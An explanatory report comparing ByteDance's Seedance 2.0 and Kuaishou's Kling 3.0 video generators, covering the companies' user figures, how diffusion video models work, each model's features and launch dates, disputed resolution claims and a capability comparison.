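# Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0: the February 2026 contest between ByteDance and Kuaishou in AI video

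## The two companies, the launch dates and how AI video generators work

Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 are AI video generators, programs that turn a written description, a picture or other material into a short clip with sound. Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 within days of each other in the first half of February 2026. The two Chinese internet companies already competed for viewers and advertisers in short video, and the new models extended that rivalry to tools for making videos. ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5, in July 2026, and Kuaishou followed with Kling 4.0 in the autumn.

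### Two rivals in short video

ByteDance runs Douyin, the largest short-video app in China, and TikTok, its counterpart abroad. It also owns the video editor CapCut and the chatbot Doubao. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, all these products use the same recommendation, advertising and AI systems. Kuaishou is a smaller company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. About half its revenue comes from advertising, according to Morningstar's *Kuaishou Technology*, and the rest includes commission on goods sold through videos and income from virtual gifts that viewers buy for livestream hosts.

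The gap between the two companies' user numbers depends on the source. QuestMobile, which tracks app use in China, counted 1.259 billion users across ByteDance's Chinese apps in September 2026 and 589 million across Kuaishou's, according to 快科技's *仅差腾讯2100万，抖音集团距离互联网用户第一还有多远* (2026). Douyin alone had 1.029 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). Kuaishou's own monthly figures are much higher than QuestMobile's. For the third quarter of 2026, the company reported an average of 417.3 million daily and 818.5 million monthly users, while the time each user spent in the app fell, according to 罗's *快手三季度亏损近10亿* (2026). In the first quarter, when the two video models came out, Kuaishou (2026) had reported 412.7 million daily and 771.7 million monthly users.

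The daily numbers differ even more. *QuestMobile 2026年618洞察报告* (杨, 2026) reports that 712 million people used the Douyin app and 198 million used the Kuaishou app on 18 June 2026, a big shopping day. Part of the difference is probably that QuestMobile counts Kuaishou's lighter "express" app separately, but that can't explain the gap in the company-wide monthly totals. QuestMobile's figures are safer for comparing the two rivals because it applies one method to both. By those figures, ByteDance's Chinese apps reach a little over twice as many people as Kuaishou's.

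A free video feed makes its money from the advertisements between clips, so it needs a steady supply of clips that hold people's attention. Other people make those clips, and companies like ByteDance and Kuaishou have a reason to build video generators because lowering the makers' costs increases the supply. The effect is clearest in AI short dramas, which are serials of very short episodes for phones, made largely with video generators. Early in 2026 ByteDance offered producers of one type of AI drama guaranteed payments of 20,000 to 80,000 yuan plus a permanent 20% share of revenue, according to 刘's *抖音登顶、红果凶猛*. In March alone producers released 47,000 new AI and comic-style dramas, and by May ByteDance was reserving the guarantees for a selection of better scripts. Kuaishou told investors that the number of short dramas active on its platform each day grew by more than 350% between January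 and September, and that advertising spending by the content industry more than doubled in a year, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Kuaishou credits AI with cutting the cost of making some of these dramas, but its figures do not separate the effect of AI from the growth of short drama in general.

The generator can also be a product itself. According to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026), Kling earns money from professional creators who subscribe and from businesses that connect their own software to it. Gai Kun, the Kuaishou executive who ran Kling in 2025, wanted it to become the new infrastructure for video creation, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). At ByteDance, Seedance gave people a reason to use the Doubao chatbot, and Douyin sent viewers to Doubao at little marketing cost, as people familiar with the company's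 data told TechNode in *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025).

A short-video company also has an enormous library of video, which looks like an obvious advantage in training a generator. It is less clear whether ByteDance used its library. Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) described alarm over the possible use of people's data without permission. For an earlier model, Seedance 1.0, ByteDance's researchers said only that the training videos came from "diverse public and licensed repositories".

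### How a video generator works

ByteDance has not disclosed the architecture, size or training data of Seedance 2.0, as DeepLearning.AI, an education company, noted in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The technical report *Seedance 1.0* (2025), by ByteDance's research team, Seed, describes the June 2025 version in some detail. Kling has the same broad design, so the report is a reasonable guide to how both families work, though it does not give the exact design of the February 2026 models.

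The first part is a compressor. Raw video is too bulky to generate directly: a five-second clip at 24 frames a second and 832 by 480 pixels holds about 145 million numbers, three colour values for every pixel of every frame. Seed's engineers trained a pair of networks called a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, squeezes a clip into a much smaller grid, and the other half, the decoder, turns the grid back into pictures. Each cell of the grid stands for a block 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and four frames long, and holds 48 numbers in place of the original 3,072. The compression ratio is therefore

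48 / (3 × 4 × 16 × 16) = 1/64

and the five-second clip shrinks to roughly 2.3 million numbers. All later work happens on this grid. The price is that the decoder sets a ceiling on quality, because no detail that it cannot rebuild will ever reach the screen.

The second part produces the grid itself, by a method called diffusion. During training, engineers take the grid of a real clip, call it x, and mix it with random noise ε. In one common version of the method the mixture is

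z = (1 − t)x + tε

where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives z, t and a caption, and training adjusts it until it can predict the difference ε − x, that is, the direction in which the noise lies. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1, asks the network for that direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until t reaches 0. The decoder then turns the finished grid into video. Every step costs a full run of a large network, which is why these systems are slow and expensive. ByteDance's engineers cut the number of steps by training a faster version to imitate many small steps with a few large ones. With other optimisations, this brought a five-second clip in high definition down to 41.4 seconds of computing on Nvidia's L20 chip.

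The network is a transformer, the same type used in chatbots. Its central operation, attention, computes each grid cell's new value as a weighted mixture of information from other cells. The model learns during training how the weights should depend on the cells' contents. In Seedance 1.0, some layers apply attention within a single frame, which keeps a face or a room coherent, and others apply it across frames, which keeps motion smooth. This split reduces the amount of computation. Kling's engineers have instead used full attention over space and time together.

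A language model converts the prompt into numbers, which the attention layers process together with the picture. The captions in the training data are long and describe actions, camera movement, appearance and style, whereas users tend to type a sentence. Seed's team therefore added a second language model that rewrites the user's prompt as a full caption before it reaches the generator. This caption may contain many details that the user never asked for.

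To accept pictures as input, Seedance 1.0 attaches to the noisy grid a second grid, which holds any frames the user has supplied and is blank elsewhere, and a mask of ones and zeros marking the frames to follow. The task is text-to-video (generation from words alone) if the second grid is entirely blank, and image-to-video if it contains a starting picture. In reference-to-video, the user supplies a photograph, a clip or a recording, and the result has to imitate or reuse something from it, such as a face, a camera movement or a voice, but need not show the original. A common method is to encode the reference material and place it alongside the grid, where attention can draw on it at every step. ByteDance has not published its own method for Seedance 2.0.

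Models also learn to cut between shots from their training data. Seed's engineers divided long videos into pieces of at most 12 seconds, some with several shots, and gave each shot its own caption. A model trained on such pieces can produce a wide view, a cut and a close-up in one go, a capability called multi-shot generation. Seedance 1.0 first made clips at low resolution, then a second diffusion model enlarged them and added detail.

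Sound was the newest addition. Earlier generators produced silent clips, and users added speech and effects afterwards in other tools, so the sound often failed to match lips and footsteps. With native audio, the program generates the soundtrack together with the picture. Broadly, engineers compress sound much as they compress video and have the network remove noise from both at once, so that attention can link the sound of a door closing to the frame in which it closes. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 used two parallel streams, one for picture and one for sound, while Seedance 2.0 generates both jointly in a single system.

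### Why faces, motion and voices drift

The process keeps no record of a character, such as a 3D model or photograph, between shots. Each generation starts from new random noise, and the words "a woman in a red coat" fit millions of faces, so a user who makes two shots separately will usually get two different women.

Generating both shots together helps, because attention can carry the face from the first into the second. But the network relies most on neighbouring frames looking almost alike, and across a cut they don't. If the woman was far away or had her back turned in the first shot, the network has little of her face to carry over. At 832 by 480 pixels, a face 32 pixels across covers only a two-by-two patch of the compressed grid, so the network fills in the eyes and skin of the close-up from general patterns in its training data. The result is a plausible face that isn't quite the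 same one.

Errors in motion have a related cause. The network has learned what moving things usually look like, but nothing in it fixes the length of an arm or the weight of a ball. A slow walk is easier to generate because it resembles countless training clips. When two people wrestle, they hide and reveal each other's limbs in combinations that may never have appeared in the training data, so an arm can vanish or end up on the wrong person. If a user extends a clip by feeding its last frames into a new generation, the new footage builds on any mistakes in those frames.

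The script sets the words but not the voice, so a new clip can bring a different pitch, age or accent. In a scene with two speakers, the model must also match each voice to the right mouth, a problem that is only partly solved. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers among the faults of the company's newer model, and also identifies room for improvement in keeping several characters consistent at once.

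References are the main remedy, since a photograph or a voice sample specifies what a description leaves open. Both February models emphasize them heavily, largely because of cost. Analysts at Hua Chuang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, compared the older way of working to "gacha", the lottery-style draws in mobile games, because creators ran the same request repeatedly in the hope of a good result and paid for every attempt. The analysts consider this unpredictable cost the main obstacle to selling AI video to businesses, according to Deep News' *Diverging Corporate Strategies in the Multimodal "DeepSeek Era"*. If one clip in five is usable, a usable clip costs five times the list price, and the cost could rise further if the clip must also match the previous shot.

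### Earlier versions and the launch calendar

Kling is a year older than Seedance. It opened for public testing in June 2024 and went through versions 1.6, 2.0 and 2.1 before Kuaishou unveiled 2.5 Turbo in September 2025 and Kling 2.6 in December. ByteDance entered AI video with its Jimeng app in the summer of 2024, weeks after Kling appeared. It published its report on Seedance 1.0 in June 2025 and released Seedance 1.5 Pro on 16 December, according to the list of models in *TREND-10K* (2026), a research paper on judging video quality.

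Published dates for the February launches conflict. The company's earliest announcement of Kling 3.0 is a post by the Kling AI account on X on 4 February 2026, which the news site ForkLog reprinted in *Sora rival masters complex video editing*. Kling AI (2026) issued a press release from Beijing on 5 February, and its parent company issued its own, *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026), from Hong Kong a day later. The Hua Chuang analysts instead date the upgrade to 31 January. They may have meant an earlier preview, but that date matches none of these announcements, so 4 February is the better one to use. Kuaishou at first gave access only to its "Ultra" subscribers, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step*.

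Seedance 2.0 can be dated to about 7 February, when a limited test began, or to 12 February, when ByteDance officially launched it. The Hua Chuang analysts and Asia Society's *China 5*, a weekly briefing on Chinese affairs, both give 7 February. On 9 February only a small group of users had access, through ByteDance's video creation service Jimeng and its editing app Jianying, according to ChatAI's *ByteDance Introduces Seedance 2.0 With Longer, Multi-Shot AI Video Generation* (2026). Caixin's timeline places the launch on 9 February, the day well-known Chinese creators published their first reviews. ByteDance's formal notice, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), is dated 12 February and opens with the words "We recently launched", which fits a test that was already under way.

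Seedance 2.0's identification number suggests that ByteDance had a finished version of the model a week before Kuaishou announced Kling 3.0. The number ends in 260128, which appears to be a date, 28 January 2026. The numbers of the two previous Seedance models also end in apparent dates, one day and two weeks before those models were published. Kuaishou's launch could still have influenced ByteDance's decision to let people try Seedance 2.0 within the next three days.

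The Spring Festival, or Lunar New Year, gave both companies a more obvious reason to hurry. It is China's longest holiday, and in 2026 it officially began on 15 February and lasted nine days, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people travel, visit relatives and spend long hours on their phones, so technology companies compete to have something new ready by then. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had its breakout success over the previous year's holiday. ByteDance and Alibaba both released new image models on 10 February 2026, and ByteDance released a new language model, announced in *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), on 14 February, the day before the holiday. ByteDance also had a role in the state broadcaster's New Year gala, one of the country's most-watched programmes. KrASIA's *Doubao hits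 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reported before the broadcast that ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, had signed up as the exclusive AI cloud partner and that Doubao would provide the interactive features.

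## Kling 3.0: what Kuaishou released

Kuaishou used the name Kling 3.0 for four models: Video 3.0, Image 3.0 and a more capable "Omni" version of each. The video models make clips with sound, and the image models make still pictures that users can feed to the video models. Some of the confusion about Kling 3.0, especially about its resolution, probably comes from people mixing up the four models.

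### The four models

Video 3.0 needs only a written prompt to generate a clip of 3 to 15 seconds, with or without sound. The user can add a picture as the first frame, or two as the first and last frames. The user can also attach an "element", Kuaishou's word for a saved character or object that should look the same in every clip.

Video 3.0 Omni accepts more material and can change existing footage, such as by removing an object or replacing the background. According to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026), one request can include up to seven images and elements, or up to four if it also includes a video, which must be 3 to 10 seconds long. At launch, Omni could not generate sound for requests that included a video.

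Image 3.0 makes a picture from a description or from up to ten reference images, and edits pictures on instruction. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) gives sample instructions that include turning a blue cup red and making a cat smaller. Image 3.0 can also take one picture of a character and show the same character from the side, from behind or from above, which is more useful to video makers because an element needs pictures like these. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 and IMAGE 3.0 Omni* advises users to state which subject, style or tone each reference picture should contribute. Image 3.0 Omni makes a series of related pictures, such as storyboard frames, from one or several references, according to Kling AI's *Kling Image 3.0 Omni*.

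### What Video 3.0 added

Each video model replaced an older one. Video 3.0 took over from Video 2.6, which could generate sound but had no elements. Omni took over from Video O1, which had elements but made silent clips. Kuaishou compared 2.6 with 3.0 in Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026):

| Function | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-video | Yes | Yes |
| Image-to-video | Yes | Yes |
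| First and last frames set by the user | Yes | Yes |
| Native audio | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-shot generation | No | Yes |
| Starting picture combined with an element | No | Yes |
| Matching lines to three or more characters | No | Yes |
| Speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish | No | Yes |
| Dialects and accents | No | Yes |
| Clips of 15 seconds | No | Yes |
| Free choice of length | No | Yes |

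The upgrade was somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Video 2.6 already produced speech in Chinese and English and clips of up to 10 seconds, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025). O1 let users choose any length from 3 to 10 seconds and build an element from several pictures. A good part of the upgrade therefore came from combining the two models' functions. Neither older model could cut between shots, produce a 15-second clip in one generation or attach a voice to an element.

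### Cuts, characters and voices

Two switches control multi-shot generation. With "Multi-Shot" off, Video 3.0 produces one continuous shot. With it on, the program divides the scene into shots and picks the framing and camera angle for each, though it may still return a single shot if that suits the description better. A second switch, "Custom Multi-Shot", lets the user set the number of shots and write the length and content of each. The longest example in the guide has six shots, and *Kling 3.0*, a page by the reseller OpenCreator, gives six as the maximum. The automatic mode is useful for trying out an idea, but a scene that has to follow a script needs the custom mode.

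To keep a character's face the same, the user first builds an element from two to four pictures or from a 3- to 8-second video that shows only that character. Video 3.0 can combine the element with a starting picture, which Kuaishou advertises as a world first. This helps because a starting picture shows the character from only one side. In one of Kuaishou's examples, the camera moves around to the front of a girl, who lifts her head and smiles. If the starting picture doesn't show her face clearly, the model has to make one up unless the element includes a front view. Kuaishou shows the results with and without the element side by side.

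An element can also include a voice. If the user builds the element from a video, Kling copies the voice along with the face. For an element built from pictures, the user can upload a recording of one person speaking, ideally 5 to 30 seconds long and without background noise, or choose a ready-made voice. Once an element has a voice, Kuaishou recommends leaving the voice out of the prompt, presumably because a description could conflict with the stored one.

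For dialogue, the user writes each line next to the name or description of the character who speaks it. One example has a mother, father, boy and girl commenting in turn on a film, each in a different tone. Characters can speak different languages in the same scene, and the user can ask for an accent by naming it. The Chinese varieties Kuaishou lists include Cantonese, Sichuanese and the speech of Beijing, Taiwan and the Northeast, and the English ones include American, British and Indian. The program translates lines written in a language outside the five it supports, such as French, into English.

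The last addition is legible text, both on objects in a starting image and in newly generated scenes. Small letters, like small faces, are hard to generate because a few wrong pixels change them, and viewers notice a misspelled brand name at once. Kuaishou aims this feature at online shops and advertisers. Its examples include the name on a perfume bottle as the camera circles it and the word "KLING" on a swinging baseball bat.

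Kuaishou chose all these examples itself, so they show what the model can do on a good attempt but not how many attempts a user should expect to pay for.

### A ten-second scene on a train

One example in the Kling AI guide to Omni is a conversation between two travellers, Mike and Cindy. The user starts by making an element for each of them from a few seconds of video, which settles their faces and voices. (A saved video element evidently doesn't count as video input, since the scene has sound.) The user then adds a still picture as a further reference and writes the scene as a list of shots:

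| Shot | Length | Picture | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 second | Mike and Cindy sit facing each other on an old green train | None |
| 2 | 2 seconds | Close-up of Cindy in profile, looking out of the window | She asks where they are going |
| 3 | 3 seconds | Close-up of Mike looking at her | He describes a place where summer never ends |
| 4 | 2 seconds | Cindy turns to him, smiles and nods | She tells him that she loves summer |
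| 5 | 2 seconds | Wide shot of the two smiling at each other | None |

The shots total ten seconds, so the scene costs 120 credits at 12 credits a second, the rate for 1080p with sound. The user submits the list as one request and receives one file that includes the four cuts and the soundtrack.

The elements help most when the shot changes. The opening shot lasts one second and shows both faces at a distance, so the model can take little facial detail from it for the close-ups. The elements supply that detail for Cindy's face in the second shot and Mike's in the third. Cindy's element also keeps her voice the same in the second and fourth shots, though Mike speaks between them.

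However, the plan gives Mike too little time for his line, which is 15 words long in the original. He has three seconds to say it, which works out at 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation, so the model has to rush the line or let it spill into the next shot. Six seconds would be comfortable. The scene would then last 13 seconds, still within the limit, and cost 36 credits more. Custom shots give the user control over timing, but the user also has to work out how long each shot needs to be.

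### Did Kling 3.0 produce 4K video?

Kling 3.0 did not generate 4K video at launch. The two user guides of 6 February list only 720p and 1080p for both video models. In its launch announcement, Kling AI mentioned 2K and 4K output only for Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni, and The Decoder's report on the release also listed 4K under image generation.

Other pages wrongly described Kling 3.0 as producing 4K video. Personal View's *Kling 3.0 AI Video Model Introduced* has "Native 4K" in its headline, and OpenCreator advertised 4K video as the model's first key feature. The most likely cause is the name that Image 3.0 and Video 3.0 share. A user could make a 4K still with Image 3.0 and animate it with Video 3.0, but the clip would be 1080p at most.

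Kuaishou added what it calls "native" 4K video to the 3.0 series on 23 April 2026 (Kling AI, 2026). A 4K frame has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, four times as many as a 1080p frame. Kuaishou uses "native" to mean that the detail comes from the generation stage, not from separate software that enlarges a finished clip, according to its announcement on Barchart, *Kling AI Unveils Industry-First Native 4K Mode to Support Cinematic-Level Output*.

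The difference matters because enlarging software has to invent detail, and it may get faces wrong. Wonder Studios, a production company that Kuaishou quotes as a customer, complained that such tools tend to alter its characters. Kuaishou also points to crowd scenes in *Born of the Tide*, an AI-made animated feature in which dozens of characters can share one frame. A face 32 pixels wide at 1080p is 64 pixels wide in 4K, which leaves more room for the eyes and mouth. Kuaishou selected the customers who gave this testimony, so it is stronger evidence that professionals want 4K than that Kling delivers it well.

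### What is known of the architecture

Kuaishou published no technical documentation with Kling 3.0. The model is also closed, so customers can send it requests but cannot download or inspect it, according to *Kling API*, a page by the reseller Apiframe. The best available guide to how it works is *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (Chen, Ci and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Kuaishou's engineers on the system behind O1. It describes a design with three main parts.

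The first part of Kling-Omni is a prompt enhancer, which expands the user's request much as the rewriting model in Seedance 1.0 does. The second is the generator, a diffusion transformer, which is a type of model ByteDance also uses. A model trained on both pictures and text helps convert the user's words, images and clips into the same kind of numerical representation, so that the generator can process them together. Replacing a coat in existing footage, for instance, involves a sentence, a photograph of the new coat and the footage itself. Older tools often used a separate model for each operation and passed the result from one to the next, so errors accumulated. Kling-Omni avoids this by handling combined instructions in one generation. The third part is a super-resolution stage that enlarges the result, as in Seedance 1.0.

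The engineers also trained a faster version of the generator that needs 10 steps instead of 150. If each step takes the same amount of computing, this part of the process needs one-fifteenth as much.

Much of the report concerns training data. Real footage rarely comes with an editing instruction and a "before" version, so the team used its own image-editing and video-understanding models to create examples. For reference-to-video, it also started with real videos and generated inputs that could have led to them, so the model learned from real movement even when its instructions were artificial. The team filtered out blurred, shaky and nearly motionless clips. For examples with people, it checked that the reference picture and the video showed the same person, which matters because elements are supposed to keep faces from drifting.

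How much of this applies to Kling 3.0 can only be inferred. Kuaishou describes the 3.0 series as building on O1 and 2.6, and uses the same term, "Multi-modal Visual Language", for how both generations combine words and pictures. It would be surprising if the company had dropped the three-part design within two months. The inference is strongest for Omni, the direct successor of O1.

It is much weaker for sound, since O1 didn't generate any and Chen and colleagues don't explain how to. Kling AI's *All You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0* (2026) describes text, images and audio as a single stream, with sound and picture generated in the same pass. This fits the joint method that other developers use, but the page is promotional and gives no technical detail. The training data must have changed too. For Kling-Omni, the team removed clips with abrupt scene changes or incoherent transitions.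 A model that cuts from a wide view to a close-up on request needs many examples of deliberate, well-described cuts, so Kuaishou presumably kept or added them for 3.0.

If Kling 3.0 still has the earlier design's super-resolution stage, its "native 4K" mode may well produce a smaller video and then enlarge it. Because the enlarging would happen inside the system, it could use the prompt and the reference pictures. That would be an advantage over separate upscaling software, though a smaller one than "native" implies.

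### Kling 4.0

Kuaishou previewed Kling 4.0 on 28 September 2026 and gave some subscribers a cheaper, faster version called Flash. It released the full model overnight on 15–16 October and began opening it to developers on 21 October, according to *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (温, 2026). On 17 November it released a successor to its image models that can generate 8K pictures and sets of up to ten coordinated images, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026).

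Several limits of the February models disappeared or moved. The figures for 4.0 come from Kuaishou's own description, reprinted by 杨 (2026), in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成*:

| Limit | Kling 3.0 in February | Kling 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest single generation | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference material in one request | 7 images and elements, or 1 video and 4 of these | 15 items, with at most 10 images, 5 videos and 7 elements |
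| Frames the user can fix | First and last | Up to 10 |
| Languages for speech | 5 | At least 9 |

The new languages are Portuguese, German, French and Hindi, so a producer with a French script no longer has to accept English. The extra fixed frames are probably as important as the extra seconds. With only a first and last frame, the user leaves everything in between to the model, and a lot can go wrong in 30 seconds. Ten frames let the user set where a character should be about every three seconds. *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* (杨) reports that users can also extend a clip repeatedly, up to two minutes in total. Each extension can inherit mistakes from the footage before it, though.

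The soundtrack is now in stereo, so the sound of a passing car can move from the left speaker to the right. Kling 4.0 also accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a scene description of several pages.

Kuaishou announced 10-bit HDR for Kling 4.0, a format with 1,024 brightness levels for each colour, compared with 256 in ordinary 8-bit video. The finer steps keep detail in bright and dark areas and give editors more freedom to adjust the colours later. At the preview, the company marked HDR output in 4K and 1080p as "coming soon". At the full release, 格隆汇's *可灵AI上线Kling 4.0* (2026) listed 4K and the extra-wide 21:9 format as supported. However, 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, wrote that the model "will" support them. The same sentence also puts ordinary 1080p in the future, so the wording may be loose. It remains unclear whether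 4K worked on the first day. Kling 3.0 had offered 4K since April, so it was not new in version 4.0.

An early outside test suggests that movement did improve. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, spent tens of thousands of credits on the new model on the night of its release. In one long take, a gang chases a man through a city and he knocks over a fruit stall. The blogger especially liked how a cardboard box briefly buckled under the man's weight. Another clip, generated from text alone, showed a fast dive through a narrow curtain, several performers, a flock of doves and a switch to slow motion in 30 seconds without a cut. The blogger found fight scenes clearly better than in the previous generation, but still considered randomness a permanent feature of AI video.

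## Seedance 2.0: what ByteDance released

ByteDance put almost everything into one model, Seedance 2.0, whereas Kuaishou split its February release into four. Seedance 2.0 generates video and sound together from combinations of text, images, video clips and audio, and it can also edit and extend existing footage. A variant, Seedance 2.0 Fast, trades some quality for speed. Most of the public detail comes from ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, published in April 2026, two months after the launch.

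### Inputs, clips and sound

One request can include up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references, but no more than 12 files in total. Both The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0*, written during the February test, and Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), a help page for customers who use the model through Firefly, give this 12-file limit. A user who includes nine images can therefore add only three video or audio clips. This is still more reference material than Kling 3.0 Omni accepted at launch.

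Some services set tighter limits. Cloudflare, a cloud company, advertises the full nine, three and three on its developer page for *Seedance 2.0*, but the settings further down the page allow only four reference images, one reference video and clips of up to 12 seconds. ByteDance itself allows clips of 4 to 15 seconds. Clips run at 24 frames a second, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists six aspect ratios, from a wide 21:9 to an upright 9:16 for phones.

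The soundtrack is in stereo, which Kling did not offer until version 4.0. ByteDance Seed also describes "multi-track" output, with music, background noise and voices generated in parallel. These are probably layers within one mix, because Cloudflare's service, for example, returns a single video file. An editor who likes the dialogue but not the music would have to separate them with other software or generate the clip again without music. The prompt for one of ByteDance's demonstrations, a close-up of hands scratching glass and pinching bubble wrap, specifies no background music.

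Adobe suggests using the Fast variant at 480p to test an idea and the standard model for the final version. That saves time, but the final clip probably won't be a sharper copy of the draft, because a different model generates it from scratch.

### The 2K figure

Early press coverage overstated Seedance 2.0's resolution. PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) said on 9 February that the model could "reportedly" make 2K video 30% faster than other models. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* report gives the native resolutions as 480p and 720p. A widescreen 720p frame is 1,280 pixels wide, less than the 2,000 or more that "2K" normally means.

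Upscaling is the most likely explanation for the 2K figure. *Seedance 1.0* describes a model that upscaled its 480p output to 720p or 1080p, and a service could have offered 2K files in February the same way. But no ByteDance document from the launch period confirms this, so the figure may also have been a mistake.

Higher resolutions reached users later. Cloudflare's page and the reseller Venice's guide to *Seedance 2.0* both list 1080p, and the standard model eventually got a 4K option. ByteDance has not explained how it produces these resolutions. Cloudflare does not allow reference images at 1080p, which would be consistent with enlarging the video in a separate step. But Venice allows them, so the restriction may be Cloudflare's own.

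The claim about speed has even less support. It didn't include the name of a rival model or the length of a test clip, and ByteDance's report contains no generation times.

### How a user directs the model with files

Each uploaded file gets a name, such as Image1, Video1 or Audio1. In the prompt, the user types @ followed by the name and says what the model should take from that file. One prompt in The Decoder's article uses one picture as the opening frame, takes the camera movement from a video and bases the surroundings on three more pictures. In an example from ByteDance Seed, the first picture is a complete shooting script with storyboard drawings, and other pictures supply the character, the setting and the props.

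According to Venice's guide, a single model handles referencing, editing, extending and stitching clips together, and it infers the task from the prompt. The wording matters because "The fox in @Video1 walks through snow" could mean adding snow to the existing clip or making a new clip with the same fox. The reseller Novita advises users in its guide to make clear whether a file is a reference or the thing to edit.

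Suppose that a tea shop wants a 12-second advert with the cartoon fox from its packaging. The owner has three files:

| Name | File | What the model should take from it | What it should ignore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image1 | Drawing of the fox | Face, fur and clothes | The blank background |
| Video1 | Phone recording of a slow walk around a table | The path and speed of the camera | The room |
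| Audio1 | 12 seconds of guitar music | Melody and rhythm | Nothing |

The owner chooses an upright picture, 720p, 12 seconds and sound, and then writes:

> The fox from @Image1 sits at a wooden table in a tea shop and pours a cup of tea. Follow the camera movement in @Video1, but do not copy the room. Use @Audio1 as the background music. The fox puts down the pot on the last beat.

With the phone recording, the owner doesn't have to describe the camera's exact curve and speed in words. The recording contains much more than a camera movement, so the instruction about the room is needed to specify which part the model should use.

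The result may still match the supplied material only roughly. On tasks that borrow movement from a video, ByteDance's testers gave the model 2.60 out of 3 for following the user's instructions but only 2.64 out of 5 for matching the reference. The model may also imitate the guitar piece instead of using the recording itself, in which case the owner can lay the original over the clip in an editing program. To get a similar clip after slightly changing the prompt, the owner can enter a "seed" in Adobe's version, a number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts.

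Now suppose the clip is good, except that the fox pours from a metal teapot and the shop sells clay ones. The owner starts a new request with the clip, which becomes Video1, and a photograph of a clay teapot, which becomes Image1. The prompt is "In @Video1, replace the teapot with the one in @Image1 and keep everything else the same."

The owner can make the advert longer by extending the existing shot or by continuing the story in a new one. For an extension, the prompt "Extend @Video1 by 5 seconds; the fox lifts the cup and blows on the steam" should add footage without a visible join. An extension can also go before the start of the clip, to show the fox walking up to the table. A continuation could show a customer who sees the fox through the window. In both cases, the owner can attach the original drawing again to give the model a reference for the fox's face besides the clip.

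A cartoon is also easier for legal reasons. ByteDance Seed requires identity verification or prior legal permission for references that show real people. Adobe blocks reference pictures and videos with real faces, though its customers can still describe a person in words.

Kling 3.0 Omni could have taken the fox from a picture and the movement from a video, but the advert would have been silent, because at launch the model generated no sound when a request included a video.

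### Functions that Kling 3.0 Omni lacked

The *Seedance 2.0* report compares four models on 22 reference and editing tasks and marks each task as supported or unsupported. Besides the two Kling models, it includes Vidu Q2 Pro, from the Chinese company ShengShu. Grouped by type, the numbers of supported tasks are:

| Type of task | Tasks | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 Omni | Kling O1 | Vidu Q2 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
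| Reusing a subject's appearance or voice | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Copying movement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying a visual effect or creative idea | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a style | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Editing the picture | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuing or extending a clip | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks that none of them supports | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

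Kling 3.0 Omni therefore lacked three types of function. The first is visual-effects reference, where the user uploads a clip of an effect, such as a dancer dissolving into petals, and asks for the same effect on a different subject. The second is style reference, where a picture or clip supplies only the look, such as that of an ink painting. The third is continuing and extending clips. Kling users could partly do this by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, but a still frame contains no information about the speed of motion or the soundtrack.

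The totals of 20 and 9 exaggerate the difference because ByteDance counts variants of the same function separately. For example, it counts a style picture, a style video, and each of these combined with a picture of a subject as four tasks. Kling 3.0 Omni covers three of the six types of task that at least one model supports. ByteDance also chose the list, which leaves out strengths of Kling such as setting the length of each shot.

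"Unsupported" also doesn't always seem to mean that a model refuses the task. According to the same report, rival models often treat a request for a style and a subject as a request to edit a picture, and Kling 3.0 Omni does so most often, so ByteDance's testers must have got some kind of result from it. Oddly, the older Kling O1 supports all four style tasks, while its successor supports none. Kuaishou may have dropped the function, or the testers may have judged the results too poor to count.

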